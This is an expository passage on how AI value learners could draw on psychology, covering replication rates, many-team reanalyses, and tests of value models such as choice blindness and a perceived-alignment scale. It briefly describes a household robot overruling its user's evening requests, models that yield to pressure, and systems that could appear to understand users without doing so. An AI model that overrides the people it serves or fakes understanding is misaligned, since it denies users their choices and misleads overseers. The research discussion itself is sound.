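Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tried to cover human behaviour much more broadly in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and the participant's choices so far.

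Centaur covers a wider range of tasks than any hand-built model. It predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did, in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also did well when they changed a task's story or structure, and on some kinds of problem that were absent from the training data.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. They found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people typically manage about seven, and produce reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or replaced the instructions in several tasks, and Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices well. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the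 last one, rather than on what the task means.

Supporters can reply that a model may be useful for prediction even if it works differently from a brain. This is reasonable for situations close to the training data, but a value learner would often have to predict choices in unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect forecast of the man's smoking would also not show what he values, which the learner needs to know.

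The experiments used to train Centaur could be more useful to a value learner than Centaur's predictions. In many of them, participants earned points or money under known rules, so researchers have both the choices and a reasonable estimate of the rewards, which is the kind of data supervised reward inference needs. A designer would still have to show that biases in short games for small payments carry over to decisions about health or family.

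Centaur can also help improve models that people can read. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple model of decision-making did not, and used them to revise the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. A designer could look for biases missing from a model in the same way, then inspect each one before deciding whether to treat it as a mistake.

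## Checking whether the underlying findings replicate

A designer who takes assumptions about people from published research also takes on its errors. The most direct way to find them is replication, which means repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding recurs. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) proposed an organised effort to replicate findings in the neuropsychology of human values before AI systems came to depend on them.

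### The 2017 proposal

Nobody can repeat every study, so Sarma and colleagues suggest starting with *linchpin findings*, results that many other claims depend on. Researchers would nominate studies on an open website and debate which ones matter most. They would then replicate those that are precise enough to test, registering each design in advance.

For theoretical disagreements, which no single study can settle, Sarma and colleagues suggest workshops, special journal issues or structured debate. One format is the RAND Corporation's Delphi protocol, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Their first candidates come from the dispute over how far emotions are innate. Their proposal is deliberately short and includes no list of studies or budget.

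In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) called a replication effort "the most immediate next step". They had set up a project on the Open Science Framework, a public website for research plans and data, and were collecting suggestions for studies to check. The project does not appear to have published any replications since. The closest current work instead tests whether AI systems can predict which findings will replicate. The Center for Open Science describes this work, funded by the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, in *From Open Science to AI*.

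Designers therefore have to rely on replications that other researchers ran for their own reasons. Some of these cover central findings. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), for example, gave 4,098 people in 19 countries the same choices between gambles on which psychologists based prospect theory, the best-known account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. They found the original pattern for 94% of the items, so a behaviour model that includes these attitudes to risk has firm support.

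### How often findings replicate

The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. In the original studies, 97% of the results were *statistically significant*, which usually means that a result at least as strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Only 36% of the replications were significant. The replication teams judged that 39% had succeeded, the figure that The New York Times (2026) quotes. About half of the findings from cognitive psychology, such as those on memory and attention, replicated, but only about a quarter of those from social psychology did.

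In the Many Labs projects, dozens of laboratories tested the same effects to see whether they replicated and whether results varied from place to place. The first project (2014) clearly reproduced 10 of 13 effects. The second (2018) tested 28 effects on more than 15,000 people and reproduced 15. Results varied little between samples, and an effect that failed in one place usually failed in the others.

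The largest recent test was part of a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They counted a replication as successful if it was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49% of all the papers and 49% of the 58 psychology papers replicated. Another 40% of all the papers showed no significant effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect with a different pattern.

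| Project | Findings tested | Share that replicated | Typical effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration (2015) | 100 psychology studies | 36% | About half |
| Many Labs 2 (2018) | 28 effects in psychology | 54% | About a quarter |
| Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) | 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* | 62% | About half |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences | 49% | About two fifths |

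Links between questionnaire scores and people's lives have replicated better. Christopher Soto (2019) retested 78 published links between personality traits and outcomes such as job performance and divorce. About 87% replicated, and the effects were typically about three quarters of their original size. Values differ from personality traits, but researchers study both with questionnaires and large samples. A designer can reasonably start with more confidence in a link between a questionnaire score and behaviour than in a surprising effect from a small laboratory experiment.

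Even when a finding replicates, it matters if the effect is smaller than first reported. In the psychology papers that Tyner and colleagues tested, the typical correlation fell from 0.29 in the original studies to 0.11 in the replications. A study needs about 90 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.29, but about 650 to detect one of 0.11. A learner that set its starting estimates from the original correlations would also greatly overestimate how well traits predict behaviour.

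### The probability that a finding is true

A calculation that John Ioannidis popularized in 2005 shows how much evidence one replication provides. It uses three numbers: the share of tested hypotheses that are true (the prior), the chance that a study detects an effect that exists (power), and the chance of a significant result when there is no effect (the false-positive rate).

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate. They get significant results for 50 of the true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones. So 50 of the 95 significant findings, or about 53%, are true.

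Now suppose they try to replicate each of the 95 findings once, with 90% power. About 45 true findings and 2.25 false ones replicate, so a finding that replicates is true with probability 45/47.25, or 0.95. A finding that fails to replicate is true with probability 5/47.75, or about 0.10, almost the same as before it was first tested.

An account of human values usually combines several findings. If it needs four independent findings, each supported by one significant study, the probability that it holds is 0.53⁴, or about 0.08. If each finding has replicated once, the probability is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If all four claims instead depend on one linchpin finding, so that they are true or false together, the probability is 0.53 before replication and 0.95 after one successful replication.

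In this example about half of the replications succeed (47.25 of 95), which is close to what Tyner and colleagues observed. But very different assumptions give nearly the same rate. Suppose that half of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, but the real effects are so small that the replications, like the first studies, have only 50% power. The first studies then produce 250 true findings and 25 false ones, so 91% of the published findings are true, yet only 46% of them replicate. A designer cannot determine from the replication rate alone which of these two cases is closer to reality.

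### What a failed replication shows

The replication rate also depends on how researchers define success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success to their data, and the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest figure comes from pooling each original study with its replication, which favours success because the original result is part of the evidence. Some of the stricter measures count a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger or much smaller than the original.

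López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that none of these measures could reliably distinguish successful replications from failed ones at typical sample sizes. One original study and one replication often contain too little information to do so. When López-Nicolás pooled the pairs with methods that correct for bias in the original, between 59% and 81% of them still showed an effect, but its estimated size was much closer to the replication's. For many findings, the best guess is that the effect exists but is smaller than the first study reported.

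Differences between the original studies and the replications do not explain most of the failures that the Open Science Collaboration reported, though defenders of a failed finding often argue that such differences mattered. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2016) made this argument against the Collaboration. Their complaint is fair for one study, in which Israelis originally imagined the consequences of military service, but Americans in the replication imagined the consequences of a honeymoon. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2020) reran ten of the disputed replications with larger samples and designs that experts had reviewed beforehand. The typical correlation was 0.37 in the original studies and 0.05 in the improved replications.

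The theory of *ego depletion* matters for the household robot. It holds that self-control draws on a limited supply, so a woman who has resisted temptation all day is more likely to give in at ten in the evening. A 2010 review pooled 198 tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04. The theory's supporters objected that the task in that study did not use up much self-control. Kathleen Vohs, one of those supporters, then led a test of 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, using procedures that experts on the subject had chosen, and found an effect of 0.06.

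Given these results, a designer should not build ego depletion into a behaviour model. The woman may still be worse at resisting cake in the evening than in the morning, perhaps because she is hungrier or more tired, and the robot can observe that pattern without knowing the cause. But it should not treat a demanding day at work as a reason to predict that she will give in.

### When researchers analyse the same data differently

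Replication collects new data, but results can also change when another team analyses the old data. The best evidence of this from brain imaging concerns the value signals that an AI value learner might use. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses in its usual way, and no two teams used the same method.

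NeuroVault's archived results *NARPS_IZ20* (2019) list the hypotheses that research teams tested on the same brain-imaging dataset. In one version of the task, 84% of teams found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fell as the possible loss grew. Only about 6% reported each of the predicted amygdala responses to losses. Between 21% and 37% reported a significant result on each of the other five hypotheses, which included the prediction that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum would rise with the possible gain. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

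The teams' underlying results were more alike than their yes-or-no answers. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the statistical maps and found support for a gain signal in both regions in one version of the task, although most teams had answered no. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual practice of hiding results below a threshold makes brain studies look less consistent than they are, because two teams with nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. They recommend showing the weaker results too, with fainter colours for weaker evidence.

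That explains only part of the disagreement. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition of each region to every team's map, the answers still varied about as much. Seven teams' maps of the gain signal also ran opposite to most of the others. At least four of those teams had failed to separate the response to gains from the brain's general response to the task. A value learner that relied on one of these analyses could mistake a sign of value for its opposite. Designers who use imaging results should therefore ask for several analyses of the same data and pool them.

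The problem also occurs outside brain imaging. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* describes 71 teams that used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. It reports that a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17% significantly positive, and that the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain the difference.

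In a broader test, published conclusions held up better than the estimated sizes of effects. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports reanalyses of one claim from each of 100 studies, with at least five analysts per claim. Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion and 2% found the opposite effect, but only 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate. A designer can therefore put some trust in a published finding that sleep affects mood, but should allow a wide margin around the published estimate when using it to decide how much weight a reward function gives the woman's sleep.

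Flexible analysis also makes false findings more common. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that, for each hypothesis, at least four methods in actual use gave a significant result, so a researcher who tried several methods could usually report one. If this raised the false-positive rate in the earlier calculation from 5% to 20%, the probability that a significant finding is true would be 50/230, or about 0.22.

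### Linking brain measures to lasting traits

Some proposals for value learning need a different kind of evidence, which links a person's brain to a lasting trait. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used data from about 50,000 people to find out how many people such a study needs. They compared brain structure and connectivity with traits such as cognitive ability and symptoms of mental illness.

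The links were tiny, with a median correlation of 0.01 in the main sample. The strongest 1% were above 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people. A typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. At that size, chance alone can shift a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction, so a small study that finds a strong link has probably overestimated it.

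| People in the study | What Marek and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | About 5% of links replicated |
| 1,964 | 25% of links replicated |
| 2,200 | 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.06, without correcting for the number of links tested |
| 9,500 | 80% power to detect the same correlation after correcting for it |

Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, so scanning 9,500 people for an hour each would cost roughly $9.5 million. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that models that combine many brain regions can replicate with fewer people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, argue similarly for better designs. These papers give good reasons to plan such studies more carefully, but they do not make the small studies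 that compared one region with one trait any more reliable.

Marek and colleagues did not test values. Personality is closer to values, and *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* reports a failure to reproduce earlier links between personality and brain connectivity, though it does not conclude that no such links exist. For now, a robot should not infer from a brain scan that the woman values security over novelty, especially when a questionnaire is cheaper and much better tested.

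Studies of changes within one person, such as how her brain responds to larger and smaller rewards, do not need samples this large. Marek and colleagues note that such effects are larger, as are the effects of brain injuries and of experiments that change brain activity. The objection therefore does not apply to the monkey recordings of value signals.

### Deciding which findings to check first

Davis-Stober (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions*, points out that money and researchers' time are limited, and that whether to replicate a finding depends partly on what scientists care about. For a value learner, the main concern is how much harm a false finding could do. A designer could rank the findings as follows:

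1. List each finding the system relies on and the decisions it affects.
2. Score how much depends on it, D, from 0 to 10. A finding that only adds an item to the vocabulary scores low, while one that lets the system overrule requests scores high.
3. Estimate the probability p that the finding is true. Start near one half, go higher for findings that have replicated, and go lower for surprising results, small samples and flexible analyses.
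4. Estimate the cost C of a test large enough to detect an effect less than half the reported size.
5. Rank the findings by D × min(p, 1 − p) / C, test the highest first, and then update p.

The term min(p, 1 − p) is the chance of being wrong if the designer uses findings that are probably true and drops the rest. It is largest when p is one half. A finding that is almost certainly false does not need another test, because the designer can leave it out.

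Experts can help with the third step, but they tend to be too optimistic. Before the 70-team results came out, researchers traded on them in prediction markets. The prices implied that team members expected an average of 60% of teams to report a significant result, and outsiders 69%. The actual average was below a third. But the team members ranked the nine hypotheses almost perfectly by how many teams would report a significant result. Designers may do best to ask experts which findings are shakiest, and to base their general level of doubt on past replication rates.

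Three findings that bear on the household robot show how the ranking works. The first is a study from 1998 in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered snacks to office workers in Amsterdam. People chose more unhealthy snacks when they would eat them at once than when they chose a week ahead. The second is the finding by Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides that people use two childhood cues to recognise siblings. The third is the finding by Hare and colleagues that a brain signal reflected the healthiness of food only in dieters who showed self-control. The scores and costs are rough guesses:

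| Finding | What the robot would use it for | D | p | Cost of a test | Priority (C in thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier choices in advance | Following her morning shopping list over her evening requests | 9 | 0.8 | $20,000 | 0.09 |
| Two cues to siblings | Guessing how much she cares about her sister | 3 | 0.9 | $10,000 | 0.03 |
| Dieters' brain signal | Explaining why she gives in to cake | 2 | 0.5 | $300,000 | 0.003 |

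The snack study is the first to check because the robot would refuse some of the woman's requests based on its finding, and a test would be easy to run. The finding is probably right, since Sally Sadoff and colleagues (2020) found similar reversals among people in Chicago and Los Angeles who could change their grocery orders on delivery. The sibling finding is less urgent because it has already held up in six later studies, and a mistake about it would soon become clear from how the woman treats her sister.

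The brain finding is the most doubtful of the three because it compares two small groups of people, but the robot hardly needs it. For a company that planned to train AI models on brain signals, D might be 9, but the priority would still be only 0.015 because scanning is so expensive. Even so, the company should not rely on the finding without testing it. If a system cannot work safely without the finding, the company has to pay for the test or choose another design.

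Before paying for new data, a designer should check whether the original analysis runs. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to regenerate the results of 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The teams fully succeeded 58% of the time when they started from the final dataset, but only 28% of the time when they started from the raw data, mostly because they could not reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and decided whom to exclude. Such a check may take a few days and can save the cost of a replication.

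### What replication cannot show

A finding can replicate every time and still not mean what researchers think it means. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure or a confounding factor. For example, if people in one country interpret a questionnaire differently from people elsewhere, every survey there will be misleading in the same way.

Anchoring replicates very well. In the first Many Labs project, people who saw a number that was far too high or too low gave estimates closer to it, and the effect was larger than in the original study. They were estimating facts, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, so the result doesn't show how strongly anchors change what people will pay. If a high number does lead the woman to offer more for a bottle of wine, more replications would not show whether she has made a mistake or has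 come to value the wine more.

Other findings that replicate may have little to do with what people value in practice. The second Many Labs project confirmed that people find it more acceptable to save five people when one person's death is a side effect than when it is the means. Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) asked students similar questions and later gave them what looked like a real choice between letting five mice receive an electric shock and redirecting it to one mouse. The students' answers to the imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did. A value learner could therefore reproduce the Many Labs pattern perfectly and still be unable to predict how a particular person would act.

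Replication is also of limited help when experts accept the same results but interpret them differently, as they often do in the dispute over emotions. The Delphi debates that Sarma and colleagues proposed would be most useful here if each side had to name an experimental result that would change its mind, since researchers could then run the experiment. Agreement among experts would be weaker evidence than the experiment, because the prediction markets suggest that a whole field can be too optimistic.

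## Testing a value model against the people it describes

A value model can be wrong about a person even if every finding behind it has replicated. The findings mostly describe people on average, and the designer may have combined them badly or fitted them to too little data. The finished model therefore needs tests of its own, and a designer has four to choose from:

1. Does the model predict choices that the designer did not use to fit it?
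2. Does it still predict well in unfamiliar situations?
3. Do independent measures of the same person agree with it?
4. Does the person endorse it after reflection?

Designers should set the pass mark for each test before running it, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing score afterwards.

### Choices the model has not seen

Suppose the designer fits the household robot's model to 80 of the woman's evenings and tests it on another 20. If the model passes, it has found a regular pattern in her behaviour and not just memorised the 80.

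A model can predict a person's choices accurately without containing anything about her values. If she eats cake on nine evenings in ten, a rule that always predicts cake is right about 90% of the time, so the designer should measure how much more accurate the model is than this rule. Even a large improvement would not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-reversed model, which makes exactly the same predictions by assuming that she has the opposite values and acts against them.

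A model can also be damaged with little loss of accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers, on a public set of human comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a small network and about 33% for a larger one.

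The shrinking gap is less alarming than it sounds, because the order of the answers should stay the same. If people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time and 16% of the labels are reversed, only 77% of the labels will favor that answer. A well-fitted Bradley–Terry model should then give a gap of 1.2 between the two answers' scores instead of 2.2.

Wu's stronger evidence comes from using the damaged models to select answers. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests, took the answer each reward model scored highest, and graded it with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as Wu reversed more labels, while the damaged models' own scores kept rising. With 50% of labels reversed, the benefit disappeared, but accuracy had also fallen to chance, so an ordinary test would have caught that case. Milder damage is harder to notice,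 so a designer should check the outcomes a model selects as well as the choices it predicts.

### Unfamiliar situations

Twenty evenings picked at random are much like the other 80. A harder test holds back a whole kind of situation, for instance by fitting the model to the woman's life at home and testing it on her holidays.

In an invented case, the woman has had 100 minor troubles, such as colds and headaches. Each time the robot offered to tell her sister, and she said no 90 times. Two models could explain her refusals. In the *privacy* model, she dislikes her sister knowing about her health, and dislikes it slightly more when the illness is serious. In the *consideration* model, she doesn't want to worry her sister over small things but would want her there in a crisis. If s is the seriousness of the trouble from 0 to 10, she values telling her sister at −2 − 0.2s in the privacy model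 and s − 3.2 in the consideration model. For a cold, with s = 1, both come to −2.2. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, both models predict that she will refuse, and are right 90% of the time.

One night the woman is unconscious in hospital and the robot cannot ask her. The two models now recommend opposite actions:

| Situation | Seriousness | Chance she wants her sister told (privacy) | Chance she wants her sister told (consideration) |
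|---|---|---|---|
| Cold or headache | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Sprained ankle | 4 | 6% | 69% |
| Unconscious in hospital | 9 | 2% | More than 99% |

Data from another 100 colds would not help the designer tell the models apart, but data from one sprained ankle might. She is 12 times as likely to let the robot tell her sister about the ankle under the consideration model as under the privacy model, and three times as likely to refuse under the privacy model. The robot can also ask her now what she would want if she were ever unconscious, so the designer doesn't have to wait for an accident. Her answer about an imagined case may differ from what she would want in a real one, so her response to a real injury would still be useful evidence.

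*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that this difficulty can arise even for an agent that always takes the action it believes is best. The paper's example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. By the paper's equations, treatment A succeeds 60% of the time in ordinary use and treatment B 40%. Doctors then want to use the system for patients on a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease that the system might have both fit everything an observer has seen. For these new patients, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20% under one model, while A succeeds 40% of the time and B 80% under the other, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

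Bellot and colleagues also show when an observer can rule out some actions. This is easier to do if the new condition was already common in the original data, so it makes sense to look for evidence about moderately serious illnesses instead of more colds. Their proof concerns AI agents that choose optimally given their beliefs. People also make mistakes, so there are even more possible explanations for what they do.

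Passing a test in an unfamiliar situation shows that the model has captured something that generalizes, at least to situations of that kind. But a bad model can still pass if the person makes the same mistake everywhere. For example, if the robot's model treats the woman's craving as her considered preference, it will correctly predict that she orders pudding on holiday.

### Predicting behaviour from a value profile

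A designer cannot observe the woman in every new situation, but could give a language model her value profile and ask how she would behave. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested whether language models reproduce the way values and behaviour go together in people. For each of Schwartz's ten original values, such as power or tradition, they told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values it. The models then answered a values questionnaire and five questionnaires about behaviour and personality. The whole study involved more than 5 million questions.

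The researchers combined the answers into simulated populations. For each population they calculated how strongly every value correlated with every behaviour, and compared the resulting pattern with correlations from published studies of people. A score of 1 means that the two patterns match perfectly:

| Questionnaire | Average score of the seven models |
|---|---|
| Giving in a charity game | 0.78 |
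| Everyday behaviour | 0.73 |
| Personality | 0.64 |
| Choice of causes to donate to | 0.45 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.39 |

The simulated populations also reproduced the circle of values fairly well. Up to 53% of people have been found to have no single dominant value, and the match was best when the researchers represented this group with a model given no value instructions.

These results show that the models have learned much of the general pattern, but the score doesn't measure how strong the correlations are. Suppose that giving to charity correlates at 0.2 with benevolence and −0.2 with power in people, and at 0.8 and −0.8 in a simulation. The patterns match perfectly, but the simulation greatly overstates how closely values are tied to giving. A model that simulates only people with one dominant value could easily exaggerate in this way. The models may also have been trained on the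 published studies.

In the condition most relevant to a value learner, the models received a completed questionnaire instead of a description of a dominant value. The average score fell from 0.59 to 0.42, and three of the seven models scored below 0.2, though the best, GPT-OSS-120B, still reached 0.68. Even in this condition, Yehudai and colleagues compared populations, so a model could score well and be wrong about most individuals. To test the model on the woman, a designer would have to compare its predictions with what she does.

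### Independent measures of the same person

Another way to check a model is to estimate the person's values from different evidence and see whether the two estimates agree. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) compared people's own reports of their values with what a language model inferred from their conversations. Twenty people, with an average age of 23, each sent about 159 messages over several weeks to a chatbot called Day. Its instructions told it to chat like a friend and did not mention values. The participants also completed Schwartz's 57-question inventory, and a language model answered the same questions on their behalf after reading their chats.

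The language model gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Two people answering at random would come within one point of each other 44% of the time. The model's scores for the nineteen values correlated with the participants' own at about 0.58. A version of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, that gives partial credit for near misses averaged only about 0.25 across the values. For independence of thought, 75% of the answers were within one point, but kappa was 0.01, probably because nearly everyone rated this value highly, so a model could come close to most answers by describing a typical young person.

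In one error, the model rated a man low on wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a good, cheap kebab, although he rated himself 5 out of 6. The model also tended to assume that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. It gave a participant who cared a great deal about nature 2 out of 6 because he had talked about meditation but not the environment.

Agreement between two measures is good evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of two measures is right 70% of the time about whether the woman puts health above pleasure. If their errors are unrelated, they are right 84% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at 70%. Chats and questionnaires can easily share errors, because both rely on what a person says about herself. If the woman likes to think of herself as health-conscious,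 she may give that impression in both. Her shopping records or her sister's description of her would be a more independent check.

### Asking the person

The most direct test is to show a person the model's description of her and ask whether it is right. She knows things about herself that no record contains, and she can object if the model describes her as caring more about cake than sleep. Her agreement shows that she accepts the description under the conditions in which the designer asked her, but people also accept descriptions that are wrong.

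Some descriptions are pleasant or vague enough to suit almost anyone. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch but told them it was written for them individually. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Yun and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect when they asked participants to rate answers that a language model had written in the participants' voices. Depending on the question, answers based on a participant's chats averaged 4.8 to 5.0 out of 6, and answers designed to express the opposite views averaged 2.3 to 3.1. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.4 to 3.7, and some participants said these were nice, or general enough to fit any values. The difference between the ratings is therefore better evidence of a value model's accuracy than the rating of any one description.

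A system's explanations can also persuade people to accept its description of them. One man in the study had rated the importance of his country's security to him at 5 out of 6. The language model gave it a 2, explaining that the topic had never come up. After reading this, he decided that the model was right. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In other cases the explanation helped correct a real error, as when a woman realised that she had misread questions about leadership. So a change of mind after reading an explanation could be either an improvement or a mistake. When participants compared unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the chart based on their own questionnaire and five preferred the one based on their chats.

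### Defending choices they did not make

*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first major experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

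Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found the same effect with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 statements, then discussed some of the answers with them. By then, a hidden slip of paper had reversed the meaning of two of the statements, so that someone who had opposed mass surveillance of email, for instance, now appeared to support it. People corrected 47% of the reversals, either at once or when questioned afterwards. But 69% accepted at least one, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. Even when people had chosen the most extreme rating, they missed 31% of the reversals.

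Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of task that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice, but four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps.

Participants may have noticed the swap but been too polite to mention it. Hall and colleagues reply that they had promised participants not to judge their opinions, that people could easily claim to have misread a question, and that most seemed surprised when they learned about the swap. However, 40% of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some of their explanations fitted the answer they had originally chosen. Wu argues that this makes no difference to developers, who record only the label. But it matters for value learning, because someone who notices a mistake and stays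 silent still has her original preference, and a better way of asking might reveal it.

Another reply is that people had little reason to care about many of these choices. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on the answers only 56% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close calls. In Hall and colleagues' study, people with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal. The woman's endorsement is therefore more reliable on matters she feels strongly about, but it can fail there too, since people also missed some reversals of extreme ratings.

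The test may also change what it is meant to measure. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people can come to like the option swapped in for their choice more than they did before, immediately after the swap. If the robot wrongly tells the woman that she values privacy above her sister's company, and she finds reasons to agree, her values could shift slightly towards that description.

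Because of these problems, a rejection is usually more informative than an endorsement. Suppose a description is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the woman accepts correct descriptions 95% of the time. If she also accepts wrong ones 53% of the time, as people did in the moral survey, her endorsement raises the probability that the description is right to only 64%, while her rejection lowers it to about 10%.

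A designer can make endorsement more informative by asking the person for her own view before showing her the model's, and by including descriptions known to be wrong. The robot should also ask again some days later, without repeating its explanation. Using a language model to judge on her behalf would not avoid the problem. When Wu falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost never accepted the claim. But under explicit pressure, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

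### A scale for perceived alignment

In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a standard questionnaire for asking users whether an AI system shares their values. They collected 1,429 questions from earlier studies, narrowed them down with help from seven experts, and tested 106 of them on about 600 people. The final version has 13 statements in two groups. *Value understanding* covers whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user, and *value manifestation* covers whether its actions fit what the user wants. Both groups are reliable, with alphas of 0.89 and 0.91.

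The researchers tested whether the scale detects misalignment by showing people either a self-driving car that was careful or risky, or a travel assistant that planned a trip to the right or the wrong London. Scores for value manifestation differed by 0.81 standard deviations between the cars and 0.96 between the assistants. Scores for value understanding differed less, by 0.24 and 0.45.

A travel assistant that confuses London in England with London in Ontario has made a factual mistake, but may still understand the user's values. The scale may therefore partly measure competence. Value manifestation also correlated at 0.67 with a measure of how reliable and competent people thought the system was. Another possible problem is that all the final statements about manifestation are negative, such as "I reject [this system/agent]'s preferred action", while those about understanding are positive.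 People sometimes respond differently to negative wording, which could account for some of the separation between the two groups of statements.

The scale is useful for comparing how users experience different versions of a system. It cannot establish that a value model is correct, because the participants mostly judged short videos and texts, and nobody compared their ratings with a separate measure of their values. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might one day use the scores to train AI systems, but warn that a system could learn to appear to understand users without doing so. They recommend combining the scores with behavioural measures that do not depend on the user's impression.

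### The missing answer key

All four tests compare a value model with something other than the person's true values, because no independent record of those values exists. The first two use the person's choices, which include mistakes. The others use reports and judgements, which can be wrong in the ways described above. The language model gave the man 2 out of 6 for national security, while he had given himself 5. The researchers could ask him about the difference, but they had no correct score to settle it.

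Even if a model passes every test, people could still disagree about whether it describes a person's values. For example, a woman's family may have taught her from childhood that her own comfort doesn't matter. A model that gives her comfort almost no weight may predict her choices at home and in new places and match both her questionnaire answers and her sister's description of her, and she may sincerely agree with it after long reflection. Some people would conclude that the model has found her values, and others that it has recorded what her upbringing did to them. More data about her would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what should count as her values.

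When researchers set the goals themselves, as in simulations or paid games, they can check whether a method recovers those goals without being given them. There is little reason to use a method on real people if it fails this test, but one that passes may still get their values wrong.

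## Acting on accounts that are incomplete or disagree

Better replication and testing would still leave four gaps in what scientists know about human values. Researchers have studied few societies, people's values change, people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them, and some future situations will be new to everyone. A designer has to decide which uses of an account each gap rules out, and what a system should do when incomplete accounts disagree.

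### Research samples from a few societies

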